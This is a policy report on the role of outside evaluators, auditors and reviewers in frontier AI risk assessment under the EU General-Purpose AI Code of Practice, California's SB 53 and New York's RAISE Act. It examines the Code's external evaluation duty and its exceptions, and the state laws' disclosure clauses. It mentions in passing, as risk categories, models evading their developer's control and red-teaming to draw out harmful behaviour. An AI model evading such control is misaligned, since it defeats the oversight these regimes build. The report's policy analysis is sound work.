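# External assessors in frontier AI risk assessment under the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

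## The three instruments and the steps of a risk assessment

In a frontier AI risk assessment, a developer works out whether one of its most capable models could cause harm on a very large scale, how probable that harm is, and whether to release the model. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. Developers do most of this work themselves. Three instruments now govern these assessments: the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act.

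All three also give a role to people outside the company, whom this report calls outside assessors. People often call all of their work "third-party assessment", although testing a model, auditing a company's compliance and reviewing a conclusion about risk are different jobs. Telling these jobs apart requires some knowledge of each instrument and of what an assessment consists of.

### The EU Code of Practice

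Article 55(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure (CSET, 2025). A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the usual measure of computing work.

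Article 55 gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail and is the only chapter that deals with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. A company that signs (a signatory) undertakes to follow the Code, while a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but on its own page the Commission promises only a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

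In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies carry out these assessments, because the Commission also lets companies with no systemic-risk model sign the chapter. The experts who chaired the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

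Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives unchanged dates for the general-purpose model duties and their enforcement.

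The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles enforcement. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can also impose fines. The Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining these powers, and one set covered independent external evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date of the first requests as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

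*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. It also reports on an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

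The July 2025 text still appears to be current. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the original measures on who inside a company is responsible for risk and treats them as current. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office is to review the text at least every two years, which suggests a review by mid-2027.

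### The two state statutes

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a statute, so it applies without anyone signing up to it. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes. SB 53 is less strict than its predecessor, SB 1047, and relies mainly on publication and reporting. According to the law firm Goodwin, SB 1047 would have required safety testing, a "kill switch" and compliance with certain audit requirements, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 out of concern for innovation.

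New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet binding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The changes brought it close to the Californian law. The law firm Wiley finds the same thresholds and much of the same language in both (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

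Both statutes apply to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. California also includes those that have begun such training. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large frontier developer, one that with its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, must also write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through listed routes such as weapons assistance or evading its developer's control.

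The company writes the safety standard rather than the legislature, but the duty to comply makes a breach of that standard a breach of state law. In both states, the attorney general enforces this duty in court. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Each state also has an office that receives reports but does not bring cases. In California this is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it is a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Every three months, large developers must send these offices a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The New York office can also make regulations, which may add reporting or publication requirements without a new vote in the legislature.

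No federal law had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three federal attempts to displace state AI laws over the preceding year, none of them a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, the White House issued a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws.

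The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 9(b) would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, areas that cover nearly all of this report's subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft the two published in June would preempt (override) state law with federal law for three years.

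That version may not last. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects pressure for a law on frontier model safety but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

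### How an assessment proceeds

The Code sets out the order of steps in an assessment much more fully than the state laws do. A signatory must complete the whole process at least once before placing a model on the EU market, and must repeat it when something material changes, such as the model's capabilities or how people use it. Between full assessments, the signatory continues lighter tests and monitoring. The Code groups the work into four stages, but this section uses six steps because they make it easier to see where outside assessors are involved.

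1. Identify the risk. The developer lists the large-scale harms its model could cause and writes scenarios for each. Every signatory must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
2. Test the model. Model evaluations measure what the model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. They include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help.
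3. Model the path to harm. The developer traces how a capability could turn into actual injury: who would misuse it, what else they would need, and where a safeguard might stop them.
4. Estimate probability and severity. The developer turns the evidence into a risk estimate for each systemic risk. The Code accepts a number, a range, a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory applies criteria that it has defined and justified in its own framework, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. The Code calls this the acceptance determination.
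6. Decide whether to release. A signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and go round again from the beginning.

The Code links risk estimates to risk acceptance less strictly than CSET's account suggests. CSET describes providers comparing their estimates with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The Code requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and these tiers "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates. Signatories must consider the whole analysis, including the estimates, when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. However, they could define every tier by capabilities alone, without reference to how probable the harm is.

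The state laws leave the sequence of steps to the developer. A framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations, and how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The required contents that Goodwin and Wiley list do not include an estimate of probability or severity as such.

### Three jobs for an outsider

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model, and the worry is that it could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. (The case is invented, but the division of labour is not.)

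An external evaluator works at the testing step, examining the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. It might have novices attempt parts of a laboratory protocol with and without the model, or try to persuade the model to answer requests it normally refuses. Appendix 3.5 of the Code covers this work, subject to exceptions. The resulting evidence about the model may show that novices do much better with its help, but it does not show how many people would try such a thing or what other obstacles they would face.

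A compliance auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework or the law. The audit covers every step of the risk assessment. For example, the auditor checks whether the company ran the promised uplift study before release, and whether the person with authority to approve the release did so. A developer can pass such an audit and still be badly wrong about the danger, if the framework asked for too little or if the staff carried out each task but drew a poor conclusion at the end.

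A risk reviewer examines that conclusion, judging whether the developer's estimate of risk, or its argument that the risk is acceptable, is sound. The review covers the path to harm, the estimate and the acceptance determination. In the invented case, the company has rated the risk "low", and the reviewer asks whether that rating follows from the test results, whether the scenarios left out a person with some training, and whether the safety margin is wide enough. A reviewer may do this without ever using the model, but would have little to judge without access to the underlying evidence.

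The Code makes a similar distinction in requiring signatories to assess their own frameworks at least once a year. They must assess "adherence", which is what a compliance auditor checks, and "adequacy", which is whether the processes suit the risks. Assessing adequacy is closer to a risk reviewer's work, but it examines the company's procedures rather than its conclusion about a particular model.

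One organisation can do more than one of these jobs, and general wording often leaves unclear which job is meant. For instance, both state laws require large developers to describe their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and such a third party could be either an evaluator or a reviewer.

The developer makes the release decision, whatever role the external assessor has. Under the Code, the signatory determines whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable and then decides whether to proceed. It must give the AI Office a report on those risks, called a Model Report, which includes an explanation of whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed the decision.

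## When the EU Code requires outside evaluation

The Code requires any signatory with a systemic-risk model to bring in external evaluators, although the AI Act itself does not. The requirement does not apply if the model is no riskier than an earlier one, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

### The Act compared with the Code

Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The article, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, does not specify who must do the testing.

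Recital 114 comes closer. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should carry out adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On a plain reading, the "or" makes internal testing enough. Someone could argue that internal testing alone would not be "appropriate" for a particular, especially dangerous model, but neither the article nor the recital contains a general rule that internal testing is insufficient.

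As a general rule, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text) requires external evaluation in addition to internal evaluation. Its commitment on risk analysis cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 of the AI Act as its legal basis, although the recital offers a choice between internal and external evaluation. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, the drafters describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with part of the Act, so there may be other ways to comply.

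A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, is not specifically required to use external evaluators, but it has to satisfy the Commission in another way. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. It suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code. A company that tests only in-house would have to list the lack of external evaluators as a gap and argue that its own testing is adequate without them. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations.

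Signing the Code does not establish compliance either. According to the European Commission, the "presumption of conformity" that CSET mentions comes only from following harmonised standards, the European technical standards that are to replace the Code as the main route to compliance. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when setting fines, which can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

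The external evaluation duty also may not last. The guidelines don't guarantee that the harmonised standards will keep it, and the European Commission's FAQ confirms that a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time.

### What Appendix 3.5 demands

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. "Independent" roughly means not financially dependent on the signatory or controlled by it. Signatories must also conduct their own evaluations.

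External evaluations must meet the same technical standards as internal ones. The results must be valid and reproducible, and the evaluators must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic malicious actor could. Informal probing would not count, even if a well-known expert did it. But the appendix sets no minimum share of testing for outsiders, so a signatory could apparently comply by commissioning one narrow, rigorous external test for a given risk and doing everything else itself.

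The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. The Code requires model evaluations for each systemic risk that the signatory has identified, and Appendix 3.5 refers to "the systemic risk" in the singular. A new frontier model therefore needs external evaluation for at least the four risks that every signatory must include, plus any others the signatory has identified. One evaluator may cover several risks, but only with significant expertise in each.

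#### When the duty arises

Appendix 3.5 applies to the full assessment before market release. During development, Measure 1.2 requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that the signatory chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or access to the model widens. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet any part of Appendix 3.

This timing matters most for models that a company builds and uses only internally, because they may never reach the point at which external evaluation becomes compulsory. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to deepen their assessment, or begin a full one, based on findings from the lighter tests, monitoring and incident reports, but the company interprets those findings itself.

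After release, the signatory must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's acceptability has seriously weakened. New capabilities, new tools, a serious incident or a better test method could provide such grounds. For its most capable models, the signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, a more capable successor will arrive within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe for every risk.

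Appendix 3.5 applies to every full assessment, but signatories need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". For example, an external cyber evaluation done in the spring might still count in the autumn if neither the model nor the available test methods have changed much.

#### The justification for going without

If no external evaluator took part, Measure 7.4(2) requires the signatory to show in its Model Report how it met the conditions for one of the two exceptions, which gives the AI Office a specific claim to check.

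A model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office reads why nobody outside the company tested it. Signatories normally deliver the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, but they may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and whether external evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not include the Measure 7.4 justification for the lack of external evaluation.

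### The exception for similarly safe models

The first way out depends on a comparison between the new model and a "safe reference model". Samwald and colleagues let a model serve as the reference for a given risk in one of two cases:

- The model was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025.
- The model has been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.

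In both cases the signatory must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well enough to make the comparison. The Code assumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models. The signatory must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests in Appendix 2.2:

1. After identifying the risks afresh, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
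2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

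The signatory must allow a safety margin for uncertainty about the benchmark scores, the known differences and the reference model itself. The signatory makes the judgement alone, without prior approval, and justifies it in the Model Report.

Passing these tests also exempts the signatory from requirements outside Appendix 3.5. It no longer has to offer external evaluators free access after release for that risk, and it does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

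Exempting a cheaper variant makes sense if outsiders have already tested the original and the variant can do no more, because a second round of external testing would use scarce expertise for little gain. But the reference model need not have had any external testing. A model from before July 2025 qualifies even if it never went through the Code's process. This route is of little use for a new flagship, which will almost certainly outscore models of that age, but it could cover smaller and cheaper models released today.

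The Code also leaves open how to treat a series of small changes. Suppose that outsiders tested model A, that model B differs slightly from A, and that model C differs slightly from B. Each step might pass as a "minor increase" although C is clearly more capable than A. The Code does not expressly prevent a signatory from using B as the reference for C. Arguably, B does not qualify because it did not undergo external evaluation and so never completed the full assessment that a reference model needs. But the Code describes the exempted parts as parts of that same process, so it is unclear whether a shortened version counts as complete. The requirement to consider any other reasonable grounds for concern would catch the worst cases, provided that the signatory also compares C with models earlier than B.

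If both models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, equal scores are little help in judging which is more capable. The Code requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude most benchmarks with this problem, although the signatory chooses which ones to use.

A model can also lose its reference status, for instance when new evidence shows that it is riskier than its developer believed. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, including external evaluation. This rule does not require the signatory to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

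### The exception for a failed search

Appendix 3.5 also excuses a signatory that fails to appoint qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such efforts, but a signatory is not required to do that much, and doing it does not guarantee that the search was good enough.

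The Code does not define "early", but its other time periods give some guidance. For most risks and methods, it treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for evaluation. A company that runs a four-week call followed by four weeks of testing would need to start at least eight weeks before the release decision, plus any time for contracts and security checks. A company that opened its call a month before launch would struggle to describe the search as early.

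The appendix also does not limit the reasons a search may fail. There may be no one with the expertise, or the experts may be busy or reject the terms. An evaluator who needs confidential information but will not agree to protect it does not count as adequately qualified, so a signatory could cause its own search to fail by insisting on unreasonably strict confidentiality terms. The Code's instruction to interpret its measures by their purpose would count against such a company, although Samwald and colleagues include no specific rule against this.

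A signatory that fails to find an external evaluator can still release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The natural place to do so is the safety margin. A wider margin could put a model that was just inside the signatory's limit outside it, and the signatory would then have to add safeguards or restrict the release. But the Code does not specify how much wider the margin should be, and the signatory could acknowledge the uncertainty and still reach the same decision.

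Under the Code, small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources, but they are not exempt from the duty.

### Three invented cases

A company is about to release a model that outperforms all its predecessors on both hacking and biology benchmarks. A security firm has spent five weeks testing the model's cyber capabilities, but only the company's own biologists have tested it for biological risk.

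The company has satisfied Appendix 3.5 for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. The model's higher biology scores mean it does not qualify as similarly safe, and the company cannot claim that it failed to find a qualified evaluator because it did not search early. The security firm's work does not count for biology unless the firm also has significant expertise in biological risk. The company still needs external evaluations for the other two compulsory risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If the model had improved only at coding and its biology scores had matched those of a safe reference model, the company might have been exempt from external evaluation for biology but would still have needed one for cyber offence.

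The reporting rule is unclear about this case. Measure 7.4(2) calls for a justification if "no independent external evaluator was involved". On a literal reading, the security firm's involvement would excuse the company from explaining the missing biological evaluation. That reading fits poorly with a duty that applies to each risk separately, so a cautious company would justify every missing evaluation.

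Suppose a provider retrains a released model slightly so that it gives shorter answers. The update does not affect the provider's reasons for judging the model acceptable, so it does not trigger a new full assessment or the external evaluation that would come with one. If a six-monthly assessment falls due, the provider can compare the new version with the old one. Samwald and colleagues specify that these comparisons concern single versions of a model. If the benchmark scores match and nothing else relevant has changed, the new version is similarly safe.

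The result changes if the same update lets the model run unattended for days with access to new software tools. Its benchmark scores might stay level, but the new tools and greater independence would be known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk of a cyberattack or loss of control. The provider would probably have to do a new full assessment, with external evaluators for the affected risks, before offering the update to customers.

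**A provider that finds no evaluator.** Four months before release, a small company publishes a call for evaluators of harmful manipulation and keeps it open for 20 business days. Two groups apply. One lacks adequate information security, and the other depends on the company for most of its income. The company then writes to several universities, which all decline.

The company appears to have made a real search and found no suitable evaluator, so it may go ahead without an external evaluation for that risk. It must describe the search in its Model Report and reconsider its own test results. Suppose its internal tests place the model slightly below the level that would require stronger safeguards. An external evaluator might have drawn out more of the model's persuasive abilities, so the company cannot rely as much on that narrow gap. It could add the stronger safeguards anyway, or release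 the model to fewer users at first. If it changes nothing, the AI Office can ask how the company accounted for the extra uncertainty.

### Weaker duties to involve outsiders

Three other provisions of the Code give outsiders a part, and none of them guarantees that anyone outside the company will assess a model.

The access duty in Measure 3.5 is the Code's firmest requirement on outside evaluation. After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains-of-thought (the written reasoning steps that some models produce before answering), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish the criteria by which they select applicants. A signatory is exempt from this duty only if its model has similarly safe status. The duty's weakness is that no evaluator has to use the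 access, and any findings arrive after the model is already in use. Those findings can prompt a new assessment or a withdrawal but cannot inform the original decision to release.

The requirement for external security reviews is weaker. Under Appendix 4.5, signatories must seek independent external validation of their security measures "if internal expertise is inadequate", through regular reviews "as appropriate". These reviews cover how well the company protects a model against theft and tampering, not what the model can do. The company judges whether its own expertise is adequate, and staff who lack expertise may not recognize that they lack it. Even if the company finds its expertise inadequate, Measure 6.2 allows it to replace the reviews with another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in its Model Report. The security commitments do not apply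 to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

The duty to obtain external assurance is the weakest. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assuring its board, or a similar independent body, that its risk processes are adequate. That assurance must be internal "and, as appropriate, external". The measure mentions third-party auditors among those who might share the responsibility, but only "if available".

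Still, external assurance can be mandatory even though the Code calls for it only "as appropriate". The glossary of Samwald and colleagues defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a board could not get reliable assurance from the company's own staff, external assurance would be necessary, so the signatory would have to obtain it. The same argument applies to the security reviews. In both cases, though, the company first judges what is necessary. The Code also doesn't require a company to give a specific justification for going without external assurance of its risk processes.

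### How the duty changed during drafting

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, already proposed compulsory external testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes Sub-Measure 17.1, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The testers could have included the AI Office, and their work might also have included reviewing evidence that the signatory had collected.

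The final appendix dropped that last element, the review of a company's evidence, which is close to what a risk reviewer does. Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders only to evaluate the model. It also no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester. But the final duty is much more definite. The November passage depended on the word "sufficient" and on guidance that the AI Office might not issue. The final text specifies when signatories may do without external evaluators and what they must then report.

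The Decoder objected at the time that the first draft went further than the law it was meant to implement, contrasting the proposed testing with the looser wording of recital 114. The drafters kept the duty, but two exceptions in the final text partly meet the objection. These exceptions, which are absent from the passage The Decoder quotes, spare companies external tests that would add little or that no one is available to carry out.

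The third draft, from March 2025, had two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *Commitments Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters left out key performance indicators and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". The final text treats external evaluation in the same way. It sets no target for the number of evaluators or the hours they spend, and it relies on companies to explain their choices to the AI Office. The final chapter has only ten commitments. External evaluation appears in an appendix on how to conduct model evaluations, rather than as a commitment of its own.

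Providers and civil society had separate opportunities to comment between the third draft and the final text. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced workshops for model providers and member state representatives. The drafters also planned workshops for civil society organisations and companies that build on the models.

In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, welcomes external evaluation as a source of broader expertise and public trust. But it also calls for more detailed guidance on evaluations before and after deployment, including strong "safe harbor" provisions, which protect evaluators from legal action over their testing. The Code already has a version of this in Measure 3.5, where signatories promise not to retaliate against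 evaluators who test models after release and follow certain rules. Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent for those who test models before release.

### Guidance so far

The European Commission states in its guidelines that it plans to take into account that "the ecosystem of external model evaluators is still developing" and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. If necessary, the AI Office will work towards a common approach, perhaps with the help of a network of evaluators. A signatory with a well-documented failed search for external evaluators can therefore probably expect some leniency under Appendix 3.5, at least in the early years.

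The Office has also begun work on who should qualify as an evaluator. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualification requirements, which it describes as critical to the credibility of external evaluation. Stricter requirements would make evaluations more credible, but they would also shrink the pool of eligible evaluators, making a search for one more likely to fail.

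Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the 17 July 2026 meeting covered two safety topics: how to use real-world usage data in post-market monitoring, and "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks. These clauses typically let a developer judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already available.

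None of this guidance appears to interpret the two exceptions. Signatories must judge for themselves how early a search has to begin and how large a "minor" increase in capability can be. The AI Office can question those judgements through formal requests for information, and one set of requests in August 2026 covered external evaluations.

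## What California and New York require developers to say about third parties

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to publish information about their use of third parties, but most likely leave them free to use none. Neither law has a rule like the EU Code's Appendix 3.5. What a developer publishes can bind it, because each state can penalise a developer for not following its own framework.

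### Two clauses in each law

California's clauses on third parties are in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. New York's are in section 1421 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the first version of the RAISE Act. Each section mentions third parties twice, and the wording is nearly the same in both states.

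| | SB 53, section 22757.12 | RAISE Act, section 1421 |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each listed item | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each listed item |
| Framework item on outsiders | Using third parties to assess potential catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | The same |
| Transparency report item on outsiders | A summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved | The same |

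Only large frontier developers have these duties. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs to cover only basic matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

Unlike the report clause, which concerns one model, the framework clause covers a company's general practice. It also covers both risk reviewers and external evaluators, while the report clause refers to "third-party evaluators", which suggests people who run tests. It is unclear whether the report must mention outside help that consisted only of an expert critique of the company's risk estimate. Neither law defines "third party".

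A developer could probably satisfy the report clause with one sentence stating that two outside firms tested the model for cyber and biological risks, without naming the firms or saying how long the tests lasted. The developer may have to include the results under a neighbouring item, which requires a summary of the results of any risk assessment conducted under the framework. An external test that the framework provides for seems to count as such an assessment.

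California came close to requiring much more. The July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists what a transparency report would then have contained:

- the results of any risk assessment by a third party under contract to the developer
- how much access the third party had before deployment, and for how long
- whether the third party was independent
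- any constraints on the assessment, or on what the third party could disclose to the public or officials

The July version would also have required frameworks to describe how far external entities could reproduce the developer's assessments. A reader could then have distinguished six weeks of testing with full access from two days with a restricted version of the model. The final law contains none of these requirements and lets the company choose how to express the "extent" of involvement.

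### New York's demand for detail

Earlier versions of SB 53 called for a document that "describes in specific detail" the developer's procedures, but a later amendment struck those words, according to the bill digests on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations welcome the change to the level of detail. New York's legislature then copied most of California's text but added "in detail". A court would have reason to treat that difference as deliberate.

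Suppose a framework's only sentence on the subject is "We work with external experts to assess catastrophic risks." In California, this probably counts as describing how the company "approaches" using third parties. New York's attorney general could object that it omits which risks the experts assess, at what stage, and what the company does with their findings. A framework with too little detail is not a "compliant document" under section 1427, and a company can be penalized for publishing one even if it has done everything it promised. But New York's law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so a moderately specific paragraph would be hard to challenge.

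The change from "approaches" to "handles" matters less. "Handles" suggests actual procedure slightly more than "approaches", which suggests general policy, but their meanings overlap. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the framework among the changes that align New York with California. A company operating in both states will probably publish a single framework, in which case New York's standard will shape what Californians read from January 2027.

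### Whether a developer has to use third parties at all

The case for a duty to use third parties has four premises:

1. The framework must describe how the developer approaches, or handles, every item on the list.
2. One of the items is using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations.
3. A company cannot describe how it does something that it does not do.
4. The company must implement and comply with its framework.

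If all four premises are true, every large frontier developer has to use third parties. The first, second and fourth come directly from the statutes, so the argument depends on the third.

The third premise is weak because a company can have an approach to a practice it rejects. An employer, for example, can explain its approach to remote work by stating that everyone comes to the office. "Handles" fits this slightly less well, but a company can still handle the question of outside assessment by deciding against it.

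Both statutes define a frontier AI framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A framework stating "we apply no mitigations" would fail that definition and surely break the law, but one that gave all the work to the company's own staff could still meet it. The need to apply mitigations therefore doesn't show that developers must use third parties, even though both items appear in the same list, along with responding to critical safety incidents.

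Other wording also suggests that developers have no duty to use third parties. Both laws use "shall" for what a developer must do, such as write, publish and comply with the framework, but neither uses it to require the use of third parties. The report clause refers to "the extent to which" evaluators were involved, which could be zero. This isn't decisive, since a law could require some outside assessment in general and still allow none for a particular model.

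#### The legislative history

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That wording clearly allowed a developer to answer "not at all". The September amendments shortened it to "using third parties", which arguably implies that developers will make some use of them.

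The circumstances of the amendment make this unlikely. A second *SB 53* analysis (2025) from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September, says the changes narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They simplified the disclosure requirements and removed a mandate for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 (covered in the next section). The committee's list of changes includes no new duty to bring in outsiders. It would be odd for legislators to remove the audit mandate and, in the same amendments, create an unstated requirement to hire an assessor.

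According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, which describes the September text directly, the transparency report covers "whether the developer used third-parties in the assessments". This is probably the best single piece of evidence, because "whether" makes sense only if a developer may answer no. The analysis also describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, but that phrase deserves less weight because the committee had already used it in July about the older text.

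The bill's sponsors also presented it as a disclosure law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which the Secure AI Project and allied groups write that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using". The letter is advocacy, and parts of it describe provisions that the September amendments had removed. But if the groups thought the bill contained a duty to use outside assessors, they had no obvious reason to play it down.

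New York took its clause from California. According to Davis Polk, Governor Hochul approved the first RAISE Act on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) dates the amending bill to 6 January 2026.

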